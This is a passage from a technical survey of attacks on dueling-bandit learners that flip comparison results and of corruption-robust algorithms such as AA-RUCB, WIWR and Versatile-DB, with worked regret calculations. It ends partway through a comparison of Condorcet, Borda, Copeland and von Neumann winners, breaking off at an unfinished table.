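Lyu and colleagues analyze this kind of attack on RUCB for any number of arms. After the learner chooses a pair, their attacker uses the biased coin described earlier to decide the duel if it is between the target and another arm. The attacker leaves all other duels unchanged, including the target's duels with itself.

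The results the learner sees match a false matrix in which the target is the Condorcet winner. We call this the *planted matrix*, and the target's smallest lead in it the *planted gap*.

RUCB excludes a rival once its upper bound against the target falls below 1/2. If the target appears to win with probability q, the number of duels that is enough for this, except with probability δ, is

(√(α ln T) + √(½ ln(1/δ)))² / (q − ½)².

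When q is 0.60, α is 0.6, T is a million and δ is 1%, this comes to about 1,930 duels. The target has K − 1 rivals, so the attacker needs O(K ln T) flips. Lyu and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the learner plays the target against itself in all but O(K² ln T) rounds.

The K² term arises because the proof separately bounds the duels between each pair of other arms. The term is probably too pessimistic, since Zoghi and colleagues' later analysis of RUCB reduced the same K² to K. That analysis should also apply to the planted matrix, because the learner can't distinguish it from a real one.

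When the target has several rivals, the coin causes unnecessary flips even in duels with arms that the target already beats. If the attacker promotes X at a rate of 0.60, the coin reverses many of X's real wins over Y. This attack flips about 1,190 results in a million rounds, while an attacker who knew the preference matrix would flip 290. The paper's formula for the number of flips omits some of the unnecessary ones. It counts a flip in 27% of the duels between X and W, but independent tosses would reverse 51% of them. The total number of flips still grows in proportion to K ln T, since the attacker can't flip more results than there are duels between the target and its rivals.

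In their simulations, Lyu and colleagues used ten arms, ranked so that each beats the next 55% of the time. The attacker targeted the weakest arm and raised that arm's win rate against the true winner from 0.05 to 0.95. Each run lasted 500,000 rounds, with α = 0.6. Without an attack, RUCB soon found the winner. Under attack, it played two arms other than the winner in nearly every round. The number of flips grew logarithmically with time, as predicted. By the formulas above, ignoring noise, about 39 duels between the target and the true winner would rule out the winner, and the attacker would flip about 35 of them.

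Lyu and colleagues also varied the settings, averaging three runs for each. With a higher false win rate for the target, the attack needed less corruption and worked faster. Adding arms or increasing α made the learner explore more, so the attack needed more corruption.

The proof doesn't cover runs this short. It relies on RUCB's high-probability guarantee. For ten arms, α = 0.6 and a 10% chance of failure, that guarantee begins only after about 1.7 × 10¹⁹ rounds. The simulations are therefore separate evidence that the attack works much earlier.

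### Why low regret makes a learner easy to steer

The earlier two-arm argument about efficient learners extends to any number of arms. Suppose a learner has low regret on every preference matrix with a Condorcet winner. The attacker plants a matrix in which the target beats every rival by at least g:

1. The learner treats the target as the true winner, so its regret measured against the target is at most R, its guarantee for the planted matrix.
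2. Every round that includes another arm adds at least g/2 to that regret, using the average of the two gaps.
3. The learner therefore plays at most 2R/g such rounds on average.
4. The attacker flips at most one result in each of them and none in the others, so it needs at most 2R/g flips.

If regret is the sum of the two gaps instead, the limit is R/g. In either case, the learner's regret guarantee divided by the planted gap limits how much feedback the attacker must corrupt.

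Suppose an attacker targeting RMED1 makes X appear to beat W and Z 60% of the time and leaves X's real 95% win rate against Y unchanged. The leading term of RMED1's regret on this planted matrix is about 75 over a million rounds, so the argument gives an upper bound of 1,500 flips. The attacker needs about 240, because most of X's duels with W and Z don't have to be changed.

The attacker also chooses how hard the false problem is. On the true matrix, the same leading term is about 138 because W and X are close. If X appears to beat every other arm 95% of the time, the term falls to 19 and the attacker needs only about 29 flips.

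The argument works only if the learner's guarantee covers the planted matrix. An algorithm that assumes the arms have hidden scores may not settle on the target if the false results fit no set of scores. The attacker must also see or predict each pair before deciding what to flip.

### The same argument for numerical rewards

*Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes an "oracle attack" on ordinary bandits, in which the attacker knows every arm's average reward. Whenever the learner plays an arm other than the target, the attacker lowers the reward so that the arm's average falls just below the target's. Any learner with logarithmic regret then plays the target in almost every round, and the total change to the rewards grows only with log T.

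Raising the target's rewards would also make it look best, but the attacker would have to do this in nearly every round, because a successful attack makes the learner play the target nearly all the time. Flipping a duel's result both raises the target and lowers its rival, so the attacker doesn't face this choice, and the target's duels with itself need no changes.

Real attackers seldom know the average rewards, so Jun and colleagues also designed attacks that estimate them while the learner runs. These attacks worked against two standard algorithms. A year later, *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (2019) presented an adaptive attack that can steer any bandit algorithm without knowing which one the learner uses.

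Ma and Zhou (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits*, extend the argument to learners designed for rewards that follow no fixed pattern. Suppose such a learner's regret grows as T^a, with a below 1, and the target arm's loss is always at least ρ below the worst possible loss. If the attacker reports the worst loss for every other arm, the number of rounds in which the learner plays those arms and the total corruption are both at most a constant times T^a/ρ. Ma and Zhou point out that the attack needs less corruption and becomes more effective as the learner's regret rate improves. In their experiments, it worked on Exp3, a standard randomized algorithm, and on a version of Exp3 designed to resist corruption.

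A regret guarantee may not rule out this kind of manipulation. Ma and Zhou describe two products that attract equally many clicks. A fair recommender would show both equally often, but one seller can mislead the recommender into always showing theirs. The recommender loses no clicks, so its regret is zero. Similarly, if an attacker steered a dueling learner from W to an arm that W beats only 50.1% of the time, the learner would have almost no regret, even though the attacker had chosen the arm.

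The total change an attacker must make to the feedback also depends on how much the attacker can change a single report. In *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits*, Zuo (2020) lets the attacker change a reward by any amount and shows that the total change needed against a standard confidence-bound learner grows only as √(log T), apart from smaller factors. If the learner keeps trying random arms at a rate proportional to 1/t, the total change needed is proportional to log T.

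Some attackers don't need to alter results. In *Action-Manipulation Attacks Against Stochastic Bandits* (2020), the attacker secretly substitutes the worst arm whenever the learner chooses any arm but the target. The same method would work in the four-arm example. Whenever the learner asks for X against W or Z, the attacker shows the rater X against Y. X genuinely wins 95% of these duels, but the learner records the wins as victories over W and Z. About 82 substitutions would be enough to keep RUCB on X for a million rounds. An attacker can also add fake records to the real ones. *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection* (2025) tested this on real-world data and found that a small amount of plausible-looking fake data can significantly bias ordinary bandit learners.

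### The price of resisting a given number of flips

The low-regret argument also implies that a learner able to withstand A flips must have regret of roughly A or more on at least one problem with uncorrupted feedback. Otherwise, an attacker could steer it with fewer than A flips.

He, Zhou and colleagues (2022) prove a version of this in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, for numerical rewards that depend on known features of each option. If a learner isn't told the corruption level and has near-optimal regret on honest data, on the order of √T, then corruption of about √T can make its regret proportional to T. They note that a learner with higher regret on honest data, such as T^0.75, might withstand more corruption. *A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Heteroskedastic Generalized Linear Bandits* (2026) restates the theorem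 with the required corruption on the order of the learner's regret on honest data divided by the number of features.

### AA-RUCB: wider confidence bounds

As a defense, Lyu and colleagues propose Attack-Aware RUCB, or AA-RUCB. The user supplies A, an upper limit on the number of flips, and the algorithm adds a third term to RUCB's upper bound for each pair:

u(i,j) = w(i,j)/N(i,j) + √(α ln t / N(i,j)) + αA√(ln t) / (K² N(i,j)).

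The wider margin is meant to keep the algorithm from ruling out an arm until the arm has lost more duels than A flipped outcomes and bad luck could explain. With A = 0, the algorithm is the same as RUCB. The paper states the algorithm's regret as O(K² ln T + A√(ln T)), where each appearance of an arm other than the Condorcet winner adds 1.

This bound hides a very long start-up period. A flips can change a pair's observed win rate by at most A/N(i,j), so the third term gives full protection only if it is at least that large. This requires α√(ln t) to be at least K², which happens only after

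exp(K⁴/α²)

rounds. The paper's detailed bound includes this number, but the O notation treats it as a constant. For 10 arms and α = 0.6, it is e to the power of about 27,800, or roughly 10 to the power of 12,000. Even two arms would need about 2 × 10¹⁹ rounds.

The start-up period also makes the minimum size of the A√(ln T) term depend on the number of arms, K, even though K doesn't appear in it. By the time the guarantee applies, √(ln T) is at least K²/α, so for 10 arms the term is at least 167 times A.

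In the main defense simulation, Lyu and colleagues ran AA-RUCB for 500,000 rounds with ten arms and a budget of 10√T, or about 7,070 flips. They report that regret grew more slowly than time and that the algorithm was robust. This result doesn't follow from the theorem, because the run ended long before the start-up period would have. At round 500,000, the extra term is large enough to cover only about 154 flips per pair, about 2% of what full protection would require.

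An attacker with this budget should still be able to make the learner settle on the weakest arm. If that arm appears to win 95% of its duels, AA-RUCB drops each rival after the two have dueled about 480 times. Creating that win rate against all nine rivals would take about 3,000 flips, less than half the budget. This calculation ignores sampling noise. Lyu and colleagues don't say how the attacker in their defense simulations uses its flips, so the good results may reflect a less effective attack.

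Raising α would shorten the start-up period, but α would have to be about 28 for the period to fit within 500,000 rounds. The ordinary margin would then be so wide that the learner would need about 145,000 duels to confirm a gap of 0.05, even with A set to zero.

### What full protection would cost

A simpler fix is to use A/N(i,j) itself as the third term. Wang and colleagues do this for numerical rewards, in an elimination algorithm that needs no start-up period. Its regret is on the order of the usual log T terms plus KC, where C is the known limit on corruption. The KC term matches the regret that no algorithm can avoid when the attacker acts after the learner chooses.

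The same reasoning, applied to duels, explains the extra regret. To rule out a rival that trails the winner by Δ, the learner needs more than A/Δ duels, because with fewer the extra margin alone keeps the rival in contention. Each duel adds Δ/2 to the regret, so each rival adds at least A/2, whatever its gap. With K − 1 rivals, the total is about KA/2.

In the ten-arm simulation, full protection against 7,070 flips would require about 400,000 of the 500,000 rounds to be duels between the winner and its rivals. These duels would add about 32,000 to the regret even if nobody attacked. Settling on the weakest arm for the whole run would produce a regret of about 225,000, so protection could still be worthwhile if an attack were likely.

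When the arms have hidden scores that depend on known features, the learner can use the result of one duel to learn about other pairs. Di and colleagues use this in RCDB, an algorithm for attackers who act after seeing which pair the learner chose. RCDB gives less weight to duels of a kind the learner knows little about, because a single false result there could otherwise shift the estimates a lot. With d features and at most C flipped results, its regret over T duels is on the order of d√T + dC, ignoring logarithmic factors and a constant that depends on how sharply win probabilities respond to the scores.

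RCDB also needs an upper bound on the number of flips, chosen in advance. If the bound is too high, the dC term makes the guarantee weaker than necessary. If the attacker exceeds the bound, the guarantee allows regret to grow in proportion to T, as it would with no defense.

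## How can a learner recover without knowing how much feedback is false?

AA-RUCB and RCDB both require the user to say in advance how many results might be false, and few users could know that. Two other algorithms, Winner Isolation With Recourse and Versatile-DB, don't need this number. Their regret rises in proportion to C, and still grows only slowly with T when no results are false. They can do this only because they assume that the attacker changes results before the learner chooses a pair, and so can't tell which results the learner will see.

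### The loss no learner can avoid

Every learner loses something to corruption. In the two-arm proof by Agarwal and colleagues described earlier, the attacker makes a world where W is better look exactly like one where X is better, so the learner behaves the same way in both. With a gap of 0.05, each round costs:

| Duel | Regret if W is better | Regret if X is better |
|---|---|---|
| W against W | 0 | 0.05 |
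| W against X | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| X against X | 0.05 | 0 |

Every row adds up to 0.05, so if the attack lasts 10,000 rounds, which takes about 1,000 changes, the two regrets total 500. At least one of them is therefore 250 or more, which is the C/4 in the proof.

A learner that has low regret on uncorrupted feedback must therefore have high regret under this attack. In the earlier two-arm calculation, RUCB's regret at round 10,000 was 55 without corruption and 445 under attack, which again add up to 500.

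The attacker in this proof follows a fixed plan regardless of what the learner does. Knowing that C is either 0 or 1,000 wouldn't help the learner, because it can't determine from the results which value is correct. A robust algorithm can at best guarantee its ordinary regret plus some multiple of C, and the algorithms below differ mainly in the size of that multiple.

### Two ideas from numerical rewards

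Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme first posed the problem for numerical rewards in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*. Their learner runs several elimination algorithms side by side, called layers, and picks one at random to play each round. Each layer plays less often than the one before it and takes longer to settle. A layer that plays one round in 1,000 receives, on average, only one in 1,000 of the attacker's changes, so if C is 1,000, its feedback is almost entirely uncorrupted. When a slow layer eliminates an arm, the faster layers drop it too.

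The learner doesn't have to know C, the amount of false feedback, because one of its layers will be slow enough to tolerate the corruption. But its regret bound is roughly KC times the bound for honest feedback, so corruption multiplies the bound instead of adding to it.

Gupta and colleagues designed an algorithm, BARBAR, whose regret bound adds a term for corruption instead of multiplying by it. BARBAR never drops an arm and relies only on its latest period of play. Its regret is about KC plus the usual log T terms, ignoring logarithmic factors. With ten arms, a million rounds, and gaps of about 0.003, which are among the hardest for that horizon, around 300 changes to the feedback have little effect on the bound.

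Gupta and colleagues also give an example in which BARBAR loses on the order of KC. The attacker uses its whole budget in one period, which distorts the estimated gaps. BARBAR sets the length of the next period from those estimates, so that period becomes longer and BARBAR plays poor arms more times. *A Near-optimal, Scalable and Corruption-tolerant Framework for Stochastic Bandits* (Hu and Chen, 2025) fixes the lengths in advance and gives the spare rounds to the arm that currently looks best. This removes the factor K and leaves a term proportional to C, which is the least possible up to a constant.

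Neither method works for duels as it stands, because the learner must duel each arm against W to measure the gaps, and it doesn't yet know which arm W is.

### Winner Isolation With Recourse, step by step

Agarwal and colleagues deal with this by keeping a provisional winner, the *anchor*, and measuring every other arm against it. Their algorithm, Winner Isolation With Recourse (WIWR), works in *epochs*, which are stretches of play that get longer:

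1. It starts with a random arm as anchor and an estimated gap of 1/2 for every arm.
2. At the start of an epoch, it plans λ/(estimated gap)² appearances for each arm. The sum of these is the length of the epoch.
3. In each round it draws a challenger at random, in proportion to the planned appearances, and duels it against the anchor. It may draw the anchor itself.
4. It keeps a head-to-head record for each pair over the whole run. If the challenger is now ahead of the anchor in their record, the challenger becomes the anchor.
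5. At the end of epoch m, it estimates each arm's gap again as 1/2 minus the arm's win rate as challenger in that epoch, less a small allowance for error. No estimate may fall below 2⁻ᵐ. If one arm was anchor for at least half the epoch, only duels against that arm count.
6. It discards the epoch's win rates and starts the next epoch.

The multiplier λ is 2304 · ln(40K² log T / δ), where δ is the allowed probability of failure.

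Step 2 uses a square because the number of duels needed to measure a gap Δ grows with 1/Δ². In the four-arm example, X's gap is half as large as Y's or Z's, so X appears about four times as often as either once the estimates are good. W's estimated gap keeps halving with the floor in step 5, so in late epochs W is nearly always both anchor and challenger, and those rounds add no regret.

The cycle among X, Y and Z does little harm. If X is the anchor, Z will replace it, then Y will replace Z, and X may return. But W is ahead of all three in the long run, so it takes over whenever the algorithm draws it, and none of the others can then displace it.

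### What each part protects against

| Part of the algorithm | What could happen without it |
|---|---|
| No arm ever leaves the list | A short burst of false results could remove W for good, as in Interleaved Filter |
| Random challengers | The attacker could predict W's duels and save its changes for them |
| Gap estimates from the latest epoch only | Early false results could distort the choice of challengers for the whole run |
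| Longer and longer epochs | The same number of changes could do as much damage late in the run as early on |
| Immediate replacement of the anchor | A wrong anchor could stay in place and spoil every arm's estimated gap |

Only the challenger in each pair is chosen at random. Past results determine the anchor, so an attacker who has watched the run knows the anchor but still has to guess the challenger.

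Suppose an attacker with 1,000 changes tries to put X ahead of W early in the four-arm example. The attacker reverses W's wins over X only in rounds where one of the two is the anchor. The algorithm draws the other as challenger in one out of four such rounds, so it observes about 250 of the changes. Each of these shifts the head-to-head lead by two in X's favor, and W gains back 0.1 per honest duel on average. The 250 changes keep X ahead for about 5,000 duels between W and X.

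During that time no arm leads all the others, and the anchor rotates among the four. At the rate W and X are then paired, 5,000 duels between them take about 29,000 rounds. Ignoring noise, the wrong anchors add about 700 to the regret before W leads again. In the two-arm example, 332 well-placed flips kept RUCB on X for almost the whole run and added about 50,000 to the regret.

### Why only the winner's duels count

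WIWR's regret bound depends only on changes to results in the Condorcet winner's own duels, which Agarwal and colleagues say "may come as a surprise to some readers."

This follows from step 4. W can lose or fail to take the anchor position only when it trails some arm in their head-to-head record, which contains only W's duels. False results between X and Z can change which of them is the anchor while W is not, but they can't stop W from replacing either one. The proof then treats each round with a wrong anchor as another false result and bounds the number of such rounds using W's record alone.

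The same reasoning shows where the corruption term K²C/Δmin comes from:

- C changes can keep W behind a close rival for on the order of C/Δmin duels.
- After each of those setbacks, the algorithm may need about K rounds to draw W again.
- Each round with the wrong anchor can distort the estimated gaps of up to K arms.

Multiplying the three gives K²C/Δmin. The full bound, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ, is on the order of

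K²C/Δmin + Σ (K²/Δi²) · log(K/Δi) + Σ log T / Δi,

leaving out factors of log(1/δ) and a further logarithm in the last sum. Only the last sum grows with the horizon, so for honest feedback and extremely long runs WIWR comes close to the best possible rate.

### Epochs longer than the run

The first epoch can be "extremely long". With 10 arms, a horizon of a million rounds and δ = 0.05, λ is about 32,000. Every arm starts with an estimated gap of 1/2, so each is scheduled to appear 4λ times, and the first epoch lasts about 1.3 million rounds. The run would end before the algorithm updated any of its gap estimates.

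The algorithm does little better with four arms. The first epoch lasts about 450,000 rounds, and so does the second, because the floor on the estimated gaps after epoch 1 is still 1/2. In the four-arm example, all the estimated gaps stay at the floor until the end of epoch 4, after about ten million rounds, and until then the algorithm draws its challengers uniformly. With W as anchor, this adds about 0.031 to the regret each round, or 31,000 over a million rounds, even without an attack. On the same arms, RUCB's regret was about 400 when it first paired W with itself, and settling on X for the entire run would give a regret of 50,000.

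This heavy testing also explains why the attack above did so little. In an epoch of 450,000 rounds, 1,000 changes can shift an estimated win rate by less than half a percentage point, apart from noise. With a smaller λ, the algorithm would stop testing poor arms sooner, but the proof would no longer apply.

### Versatile-DB: two bandit learners play each other

Saha and Gaillard get a far smaller bound with a simpler algorithm, Versatile-DB, which runs two copies of an ordinary bandit algorithm. Each copy keeps its own probabilities for the K arms and uses them to draw one arm. The two arms duel, and the copy whose arm lost records a loss of 1, while the other records 0.

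Each player chooses actions to keep its own losses low, as it would with a row of slot machines, without any information that it is in a duel. In expectation, the dueling learner's regret is exactly the average of the two players' regrets.

Take a round in which the first player draws X and the second draws Y. One of them must lose, so their losses add up to 1. Now suppose each player had drawn W instead, against the arm the other actually drew. W loses to Y with probability 0.40 and to X with probability 0.45, for a total of 0.85. Together the players lost 0.15 more than W would have. Half of that is 0.075, the average of the gaps of X and Y. For any arms i and j the calculation is

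½ · [1 − (½ − Δi) − (½ − Δj)] = (Δi + Δj)/2.

This avoids the problem that a duel between X and Y gives no information about either arm's gap to W. If both players have low regret against every fixed arm, they have low regret against W, and neither has to identify W for the guarantee to apply.

As Saha and Gaillard acknowledge, earlier researchers had already pitted two bandit learners against each other, both for arms with hidden scores and for worst-case guarantees on the order of √(KT). Saha and Gaillard's new result is that this method also gives log T regret when the arms have only a Condorcet winner.

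That step depends on the choice of player. A player using confidence bounds like RUCB's would fail, because those bounds assume that each arm's average loss stays the same. Here X's chance of losing changes, because it depends on what the other player draws, and that player is learning too. Saha and Gaillard use the algorithm from Zimmert and Seldin's *Tsallis-INF* (2018), which works for losses that change arbitrarily and also does well when one arm is consistently best.

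### Weighted losses

A player sees the loss of only the arm it drew, so it has to estimate the rest. It divides the observed loss by the probability of drawing that arm and records 0 for the others. If a player draws W with probability 0.1 and W loses, it adds 10 to W's total. It draws W in only about one such round out of ten, so the estimated totals are correct on average.

The player then gives higher probabilities to arms with lower totals. An arm whose average loss is Δ above the best arm's gets a probability on the order of 1/(Δ²t) in round t. Over T rounds, this adds up to about (log T)/Δ² draws, the number that any efficient learner needs. The probability never reaches zero, so the player never rules out an arm.

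These weights also limit the damage when the attacker acts before the player chooses. Suppose the attacker changes the result that W would get in some round, and the player draws W with probability 0.001. The player probably won't see the change, but if it does, it counts the changed result 1,000 times. On average the change moves W's total by exactly 1, just as it would if the player drew W in every round. C changes therefore can't move W's expected total by more than C, however rarely the players draw W.

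### Why corruption adds only 2C

The players' guarantee holds however the losses change, so it also holds when the losses are falsified. The record the players learn from may understate W's advantage by up to C, which can add up to C to their regret as measured on the false results. Their regret on the true results can be higher by another C.

The complete bound on the average regret is

Σ (4 ln T + 12)/Δi + 4 ln T + 1/Δmin + 1.5√K + 8 + 2C.

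For the four-arm example and a million rounds, this bound is about 2,780 + 2C. With 1,000 changes it is about 4,780, less than a tenth of the regret from settling on X. No learner can guarantee regret below C/4, so the 2C term is at most eight times the best possible.

Saha and Gaillard also prove that regret measured on the reported results is at most 4√(KT) + 1, however many of those results are false. Here that is about 8,000, so the true regret is at most about 8,000 + C. This is the lower of the two limits once C passes about 5,200.

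Versatile-DB doesn't need to know the amount of corruption C or the number of rounds T. It can also run with a single player, which draws both arms independently from the same probabilities and combines what it learns from them. This version has the same guarantee, and Saha and Gaillard expect it to do better in practice. Their experiments tested only random flips, however, so only the proof supports the claim that Versatile-DB withstands a directed attack.

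### What the two guarantees promise

In the four-arm example with C = 1,000, the K²C/Δmin term in WIWR's bound is 320,000. Agarwal and colleagues measure regret by adding the two gaps instead of averaging them, so the term is 160,000 on the scale used here, before multiplying by a constant that their theorem doesn't state. The largest possible regret in a million rounds is 100,000, so WIWR's bound is no use in this example, where Versatile-DB's is a good one.

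| | WIWR | Versatile-DB |
|---|---|---|
| Regret added by C changes | on the order of K²C/Δmin | at most 2C |
| The same in the example, C = 1,000 | 160,000 before constants | 2,000 |
| The bound holds | with probability 1 − δ | on average |
| The user has to supply | T and δ | nothing |
| C counts | changes to the winner's duels, seen or unseen | the same |
| Proof covers an attack after the choice | no | no |

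Saha and Gaillard note that, over long runs, their algorithm's regret per round falls toward zero as long as C grows more slowly than T. WIWR's does so only if C grows more slowly than ΔminT/K², which is about 3,100 for a million rounds in the example.

WIWR's one clear advantage is in the third row. Versatile-DB's 4,780 is an average over many runs, and it would still hold if the learner settled on X in nearly one run out of ten and did very well in the rest. A company that runs the learner once might care more about the chance of a bad run than about the average. Some of this risk is unavoidable. Saha and Gaillard cite a 2016 proof by Auer and Chiang that no ordinary bandit algorithm can have the best possible high-probability bounds for both honest and arbitrary losses, and say that the result extends to duels. But a high-probability bound would add only logarithmic factors, which are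 much smaller than WIWR's K²/Δmin.

Agarwal and colleagues left open whether the 1/Δmin in their corruption term was inevitable. For average regret, Versatile-DB settles that it isn't.

### If the attacker sees the pair first

Both proofs fail against an attacker who sees the pair before acting, and for Versatile-DB the guarantee itself becomes false. This happens because the weighting lets a single change have a large effect. If a player has a 0.001 probability of drawing W, an attacker can wait until the player draws it and then make W lose, which adds 1,000 to W's total.

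We can estimate the damage using the argument that low regret makes a learner easy to steer. Suppose the attacker makes X appear to win 95% of its duels with W and Z, as it really does with Y. With these false results, Versatile-DB's bound limits its apparent regret to about 520 over a million rounds, so it plays X against itself in all but about 2,300 of them. The attacker therefore needs at most 2,300 flips on average, but the true regret is about 49,900. The formula 2,780 + 2C would limit the regret to about 7,400, so it no longer applies.

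The proof treats the false results as a new sequence of preference matrices, each fixed before the players draw their arms. It fails when the corruption depends on the draw, because no such matrix then exists. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* describes the same obstacle for numerical rewards that depend on known features, where corruption chosen after the draw can't be treated as part of the rewards.

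WIWR would be harder to steer within a million rounds, but only because it tests so much. With X as the anchor, W and Z would each challenge it in a quarter of the rounds, and keeping X ahead of both would take about 37,500 flips. Over longer runs, the algorithm gradually loses this protection because it tests arms that look poor in a shrinking share of rounds.

Whether the weaker attacker is realistic depends on the application. Lykouris and colleagues motivate their model partly with click fraud, in which a bot searches until a competitor's advertisement appears and then doesn't click on it. The bot sees the platform's choice before it acts, so it fits the stronger attacker better. They also give an example that fits the weaker attacker, in which building work next door makes a restaurant less pleasant for a while, whether or not the platform recommends it that week.

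### Duels among several arms

Some systems compare more than two options at once. A search engine can merge the results of five ranking methods and record only which method supplied the result the user clicked. In 2026, Akash and colleagues extended Versatile-DB to this case with MetaDueling.

The learner has m slots to fill in each round and sees only which slot wins. MetaDueling takes two arms from an ordinary dueling algorithm and fills half the slots with copies of each. If m is odd, a coin toss decides which arm gets the extra slot. MetaDueling then returns the winning arm to the dueling algorithm as the result of a duel between the two.

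Akash and colleagues assume that the winner is decided as if by a duel between two slots picked at random. Sometimes both slots contain the same arm, and the result is then no more informative than a coin toss. With four slots this happens a third of the time, so W's 55% chance of beating X becomes 53.3%, and the gap shrinks from 0.05 to 0.033. With m slots, each gap is multiplied by β, the chance that the two slots hold different arms, which is m/(2(m − 1)) for even m and (m + 1)/(2m) for odd m.

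β never falls below 1/2, so the Condorcet winner stays the same and every gap keeps at least half its size. On honest feedback the regret is still proportional to Σ log T/Δi, however many slots there are. Extra slots don't speed up the search, though. Four slots make it slower, because telling W from X takes 2.25 times as many rounds as with two, and Akash and colleagues concede that filling the slots with only two arms may waste the chance to compare more.

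Their theorem covers uncorrupted feedback and preference matrices fixed in advance, and it has no term for C. Combining it with Saha and Gaillard's result gives one. The regret with m slots is 1/β times the regret of the underlying dueling algorithm, and 1/β is at most 2. If the attacker acts before the learner chooses, and C counts the changed reports in the winner's duels, false feedback should add at most 4C to the regret.

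## Would another definition of the best arm be harder to mislead?

If an attacker reverses W's narrow lead over X, the four-arm example no longer has a Condorcet winner, and an algorithm that assumes there is one may never settle. Other definitions always give a best arm or a best mixture of arms. An attacker can overturn those too, and the number of false results needed depends on how far ahead the best arm is under each definition.

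### How often a Condorcet winner exists

The usual counterexample is MSLR-WEB10k, a Microsoft web-search dataset with 136 ranking features, each of which can serve as an arm. Akash and colleagues write that it has no Condorcet winner. But the dataset contains relevance labels rather than duels, so researchers have to simulate the duels, and whether they find a Condorcet winner depends on how they do it. *Copeland Dueling Bandits* (Zoghi, Karnin and colleagues, 2015) simulated 400,000 interleaved comparisons for every pair of features. It found a Condorcet winner under two of the three usual models of how people click, but none under the third, in which users keep reading after they come to a good result. *Sparse Dueling Bandits* (Jamieson, Katariya and colleagues, 2015) compared features by how well they ordered random pairs of documents, without simulating clicks, and also found no Condorcet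 winner.

The number of arms also matters. Using the third click model, Zoghi and colleagues drew 10,000 random subsets of each size, and the share with a Condorcet winner fell rapidly as the subsets grew. The earlier figure of more than 97% came from the RUCB experiments, which used a different set of 64 features and another click model. In one random set of 16 MSLR features that Wu and Liu used, three arms each beat 14 of the other 15. Each one's only loss must be to another of the three, so the three form a cycle and each beats all 13 remaining arms.

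Voting research shows the same effect of numbers. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) cites simulations with 15 voters in which a Condorcet winner existed 98% of the time with three options and 59% of the time with fifty. For real votes, Todd and Volić (2026), in *BallotRank*, checked elections and online polls, and *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) covers a broader collection of rankings, including rankings of cities:

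| Data | Source | Share with a Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|
| 538 US ranked-choice elections | Todd and Volić | 99.6% |
| 1,070 Scottish council elections | Todd and Volić | 98.7% |
| 22,309 online polls | Todd and Volić | 73.6% |
| Broader collection, all rankings | *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* | 86% |
| Broader collection, city rankings only | *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* | 37% |

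Comparisons of language models look more like the elections than the polls. Gharat, Karamchandani and Nair (2026), in *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback*, found a Condorcet winner in every preference matrix they tested, although many contained circles. In votes on image tasks from the website Chatbot Arena, Gemini 2.5 Pro Exp beat every other model. Below it, Gemini 2.0 Flash beat Gemini 1.5 Pro, which beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which beat Gemini 2.0 Flash. *Active Evaluation* (2022) also reports a Condorcet winner in each of its text-generation datasets.

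A circle among losing arms leaves the Condorcet winner in place, so a count of circles can make the problem look worse than it is. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) treats measures such as accuracy and running time as voters and finds at least one circle among models in 51 of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models. That count doesn't show how many subjects lack a Condorcet winner.

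### Borda, Copeland and von Neumann winners

An arm's *Borda score* is its average probability of beating the other arms, or equivalently its chance of beating an opponent drawn at random. Its *Copeland score* is the number of arms it beats. The Borda and Copeland winners are the arms with the highest scores. In the four-arm example:

| Arm | Borda score | Copeland score |
|---|---|---|
| W | 0.583 | 3 |
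| X | 0.600 | 1 |
| Y | 0.350 | 1 |
| Z | 0.467 | 1 |

W is the Copeland winner, as a Condorcet winner always is. X is the Borda winner, because its 95% win rate against Y outweighs its losses to W and Z.

A *von Neumann winner* is a set of probabilities for playing the arms, chosen so that the mixture wins at least half of its duels, on average, against any single arm. Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues introduced it and proved that one always exists in *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2015). They treat the preference matrix as a game in which two players each pick an arm. The game is the same for both players, so neither has an advantage when both play optimally, and an optimal random strategy can't lose on average.

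If there is a Condorcet winner, the von Neumann winner puts all its probability on that arm. Without W, the von Neumann winner in the example puts about 69% on Z and about 15% each on X and Y. Z gets the most weight because it beats X, which would otherwise gain from beating Y.

Each definition suits a different decision. A Condorcet winner suits a company deciding whether to replace its current product, since most people prefer the winner to whatever the company sells now. A Copeland winner suits a company that has to pick one arm even when preferences form a circle. Zoghi and colleagues give the example of search companies, for which every comparison is a costly live experiment and ending without an answer is unacceptable. Their algorithm CCB extends RUCB by counting how many rivals each arm could still beat. Its regret, measured by Copeland scores, is on the order of K² + K log T. A von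 Neumann winner suits a service that can show different arms to different visitors.

Jamieson and colleagues make the best case for Borda with an imagined vote on T-shirt designs. Design c beats every other design 51% of the time, while design b beats every design except c every time. The Condorcet winner is c, even though b almost ties with it and does far better against all the others.

The choice of definition often changes which arm is best. In the subsets of MSLR features, Zoghi and colleagues found that the Copeland winners overlapped with the Borda winners only 51% of the time, but with the von Neumann winners 99.9% of the time.

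### Is the Borda winner more robust?

Jamieson and colleagues say that the Borda winner is more robust to estimation errors, and Akash and colleagues repeat the claim. The original argument concerns errors from asking too few people, not deliberate attacks. It relies on the T-shirt example, which its inventors describe as extreme.

In that example the claim is true. Suppose there are ten designs, the eight weaker ones are evenly matched, and every pair has 1,000 honest duels. Design c would appear to beat all nine others in only about 6% of samples, while b would almost always have the highest Borda score. An attacker would have to shift one win probability by just over 0.01 to stop c from being the Condorcet winner, but would need shifts totaling more than 3.4 to stop b from being the Borda winner.

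In the four-arm example, the claim is false. After 1,000 honest duels of every pair, W would appear to lose to X less than 0.1% of the time, but would appear to have a higher Borda score than X about 12% of the time. X's Borda lead over W is less than 0.017, and a shift in W's duels with X counts twice because it raises one score and lowers the other. Raising W's win rate against X from 0.55 to just over 0.575 therefore makes W the Borda winner. For W to stop being the Condorcet winner, that rate would have to fall below 0.50, which is twice as large a shift.

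Here is the smallest total shift in win probabilities, over all pairs, that an attacker has to exceed to make each arm the winner:

| Arm to promote | As Condorcet winner | As Borda winner |
|---|---|---|
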